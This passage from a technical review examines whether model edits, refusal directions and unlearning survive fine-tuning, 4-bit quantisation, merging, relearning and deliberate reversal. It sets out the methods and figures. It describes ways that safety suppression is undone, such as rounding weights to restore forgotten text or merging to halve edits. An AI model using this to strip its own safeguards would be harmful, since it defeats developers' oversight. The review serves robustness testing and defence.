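Part of the rise in unsafe pictures may come from the filter, which blocked fewer pictures after fine-tuning and so left more for people to judge. That can't fully explain the LoRA result, where unsafe pictures rose by nine and blocked ones fell by only three. The LoRA run trained only the text encoder, whereas UCE edits the cross-attention layers of the denoiser, so the unsafe pictures came back even though the edited weights had not changed.

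The evidence that fine-tuning degrades an edit against stereotypes is weaker than He et al. suggest. They conclude that every kind of fine-tuning did so, but they measured only the size of each change, not its direction. On their bias score, where zero means equal numbers of men and women, the edit lowered the average for six jobs from 0.77 to 0.55. After fine-tuning, the average was between 0.49 and 0.61, so most of the improvement survived. Scores for some jobs did rise again, such as "CEO", which went from 0.50 to 0.70 after full fine-tuning.

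They also recommend UCE over ReFACT for edits that need to last. Their experiments can't support this, because they used the two methods for different tasks, and the appearance changes made with ReFACT lasted better than the stereotype changes made with UCE.

### Directions written into the weights

Glass and colleagues tested the same question for directions written into the weights. They took the models with their brevity edit and trained them further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from a general collection of questions and answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model wrote its own replies and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored them. The measure of what was left is

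preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − length after the edit)

A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, 0 means none of it did, and a value above 1 means replies became even shorter. Lengths are in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation, supervised | After RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
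| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

The average of 0.73 describes none of the five models well. The three Llama models kept the whole effect after supervised fine-tuning, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's score understates how much of the effect it kept, because its replies were so short to begin with that ten extra tokens removed most of the difference.

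Replies averaged 95.9 tokens after RLHF without the edit, so the edit still accounted for most of the brevity in the RLHF runs. There is no such control for brevity after supervised fine-tuning. That training might by itself shorten Llama's replies, making the edit look more durable than it is, or lengthen SOLAR's, making it look less durable.

For Glass and colleagues' second target, refusal, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after RLHF. The two set-ups used different data, and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times as high, so this difference doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two as methods.

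They also checked whether training had undone the edit itself. For a direction d and an edited matrix W, the length of dᵀW measures how strongly the matrix writes along d, and

recovery ratio = (|dᵀW| after training − |dᵀW| after the edit) / (|dᵀW| originally − |dᵀW| after the edit)

If the length was originally 2, the edit raised it to 3, and training lowered it to 2.996, then the ratio is 0.004, or 0.4%. The ratio averaged 0.4% over all 20 runs. In the brevity runs it never exceeded 0.1%, even for SOLAR, whose replies had gone back to full length.

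Training changed the weights along d about three times as much as along a random direction, but nearly all of this change was perpendicular to the change that would have undone the edit. Training apparently bypassed the edit, much as some suppression training bypasses the weights behind toxic text, though Glass and colleagues didn't trace how. Finding the edit intact in the weights is therefore very weak evidence that it still works. Glass and colleagues recommend that developers who control the software running the model steer its activations instead, because they can recompute the direction after each round of training.

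### Quantisation

Quantisation makes a model smaller by rounding each weight to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With N bits, the gap between levels is

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.230 to 0.236. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds weights to multiples of 0.1, so both values become 0.2 and the change is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different levels, 0.23125 and 0.2375.

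Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. These are scores for reciting the Harry Potter books, which the models were supposed to forget:

| Version | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
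| NPO with a KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent with replay | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

Across the methods with a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. More sophisticated rounding methods gave similar results. The retain term and low learning rate protect a model's other abilities, but they also keep the weight changes small, and rounding erases small changes. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured an average change of 0.00003 per weight in one unlearned model, where adjacent 4-bit values were 0.268 apart.

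Rounding a model's weights does not always bring back what unlearning suppressed. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the same books. After NPO with a KL term, their recitation score fell from 51.4 to 38.7 when they rounded the model to 4 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues' score had risen sharply. Abitante and colleagues' unlearning had been much weaker, so there was less for rounding to undo. Rounding can also damage memory by itself, as *Bits and Memories* (2026) found for memorised text, so the rounded unlearned model should be compared with the original model rounded in the same way.

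Most defences are meant to make larger changes to fewer parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the parts with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. For NPO with a KL term, this lowered the 4-bit model's recitation score from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 50.4 to 34.9. With another objective, the model's score on general factual questions dropped to zero.

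Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at a high learning rate and merged them into the model before rounding its weights to 4 bits. In their best case, which used gradient ascent with a KL term, the model scored zero on questions about the books both before and after rounding. With full fine-tuning, it scored 34.6 before and 23.6 after. The LoRA model also kept slightly more of its other knowledge at 4 bits than the fully fine-tuned one.

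QUAIL requires the model's output scores on forgotten examples to move by at least half a rounding step. Thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so this does not guarantee that the weights will move far enough to survive rounding, although Mishra and Mehreen say it does. Some methods seem to survive rounding without special measures. Fang and colleagues found no consistent recovery after rounding models unlearned with KUDA, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its models still recited little of the forgotten text at 4 bits.

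### Relearning, merging and further edits

Relearning means that a model recovers unlearned material during later training, which can happen even when the training data doesn't contain that material. *BLUR* (2025) warns that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can accidentally undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a case in which training on chemistry brought back knowledge of business. It attributes such recovery more to shared sentence structure than to a shared topic. Removing everything on the suppressed subject from the training data is therefore not enough to prevent relearning.

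Some defences look for weights that can change slightly without undoing the suppression. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes such weights as lying in a wide dip in the loss. In a narrow dip, a short step in the wrong direction brings the behaviour back. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to objects that vision-language models invent. A wide dip should help suppression survive a little further training, but enough training can still move the weights out of it.

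Some defences take more compute because they train a model from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old weights, but in these experiments it needed as many training steps as the original had. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during the original training. Its models, which had up to a billion parameters, needed more fine-tuning to learn the suppressed medical knowledge than models that had never seen it or had unlearned it after training. Neither defence is much use to a developer who already has a large trained model and can't afford to train another.

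Merging weakens a suppression more directly. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people commonly average a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover lost skills. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the formula:

merged weights = α × base weights + (1 − α) × fine-tuned weights

With α = 0.5, this halves every change that the suppression made, and the remaining half may not be enough to stop the behaviour. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) found that merging separate unlearning adapters by standard methods also weakened the unlearning, because the adapters interfered with one another.

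Even a later suppression can partly reverse an earlier one. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that gave a fact about the Eiffel Tower a probability of 95% before any editing. Deleting the fact reduced this to about 0.01%, and the deletion passed its test. After two further deletions on other subjects, the model's loss on the fact fell from 8.91 to 4.85, which raised the probability nearly 60-fold, to about 0.8%.

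### Reversing an edit on purpose

People sometimes want to remove an edit. A user may have downloaded a model with planted falsehoods, or a developer may find that a suppression makes the model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove edits, since it left most of GPT-J's edits working. A developer who kept the original weights, or kept the adapter separate, can restore the unedited model.

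Someone without the original weights can sometimes remove edits by analysing the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports reversing up to 94% of edits without any training or information about the edits. The method splits the edited matrix into pieces of different strengths and deletes the strongest ones, where the edits tend to be concentrated. It probably wouldn't work on edits made with REVIVE, which keeps its changes out of those pieces.

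Deleting whole pieces removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only chosen edits:

1. They take the strongest pieces of the edited matrix and multiply every entry of their vectors by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They then rescale each vector to its original length.
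2. They build a rough stand-in for the original model by deleting the strongest pieces altogether.
3. They train the gates so that the model answers questions about the chosen facts as the stand-in does. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject.

When Jiang and colleagues reversed chosen ROME edits in GPT2-XL, 74% of the answers about the other edited facts stayed the same, compared with 21% after deleting the strongest pieces. Editing the chosen facts a second time kept 85% the same. They conclude that edits are separable when there aren't too many of them. Their method needs a list of the edits to reverse, so someone has to detect the bad ones first.

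### When to retest

Tests for suppression and side effects need repeating after every change to the weights, including fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and edits on unrelated subjects. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), an early study of how such changes combine, notes that there are far more combinations than one study can cover. A pass on the released model therefore can't replace a test of the version people will use.

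Whether suppression survives quantisation has to be tested separately for each compressed version. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) treats different rounding methods as different tests, and counts a rise in supposedly forgotten answers as recovery only if answers to matched control questions haven't changed by a similar amount.

When measuring how much suppression survives fine-tuning, it helps to give the original model the same training as a control. Suppose the original model flatters users in 60% of replies and the suppressed model in 20%, rising to 35% after training on customer conversations. By the preservation formula, 63% of the effect has survived. But if the same training lowers the original model's rate to 50%, the suppression now accounts for a difference of only 15 points, down from 40.

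A developer who controls the whole process can avoid some of this work by fine-tuning and merging first, suppressing the behaviour next, and compressing last. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, but can release the test prompts and scoring rules with them so that anyone who changes the model can rerun the tests.
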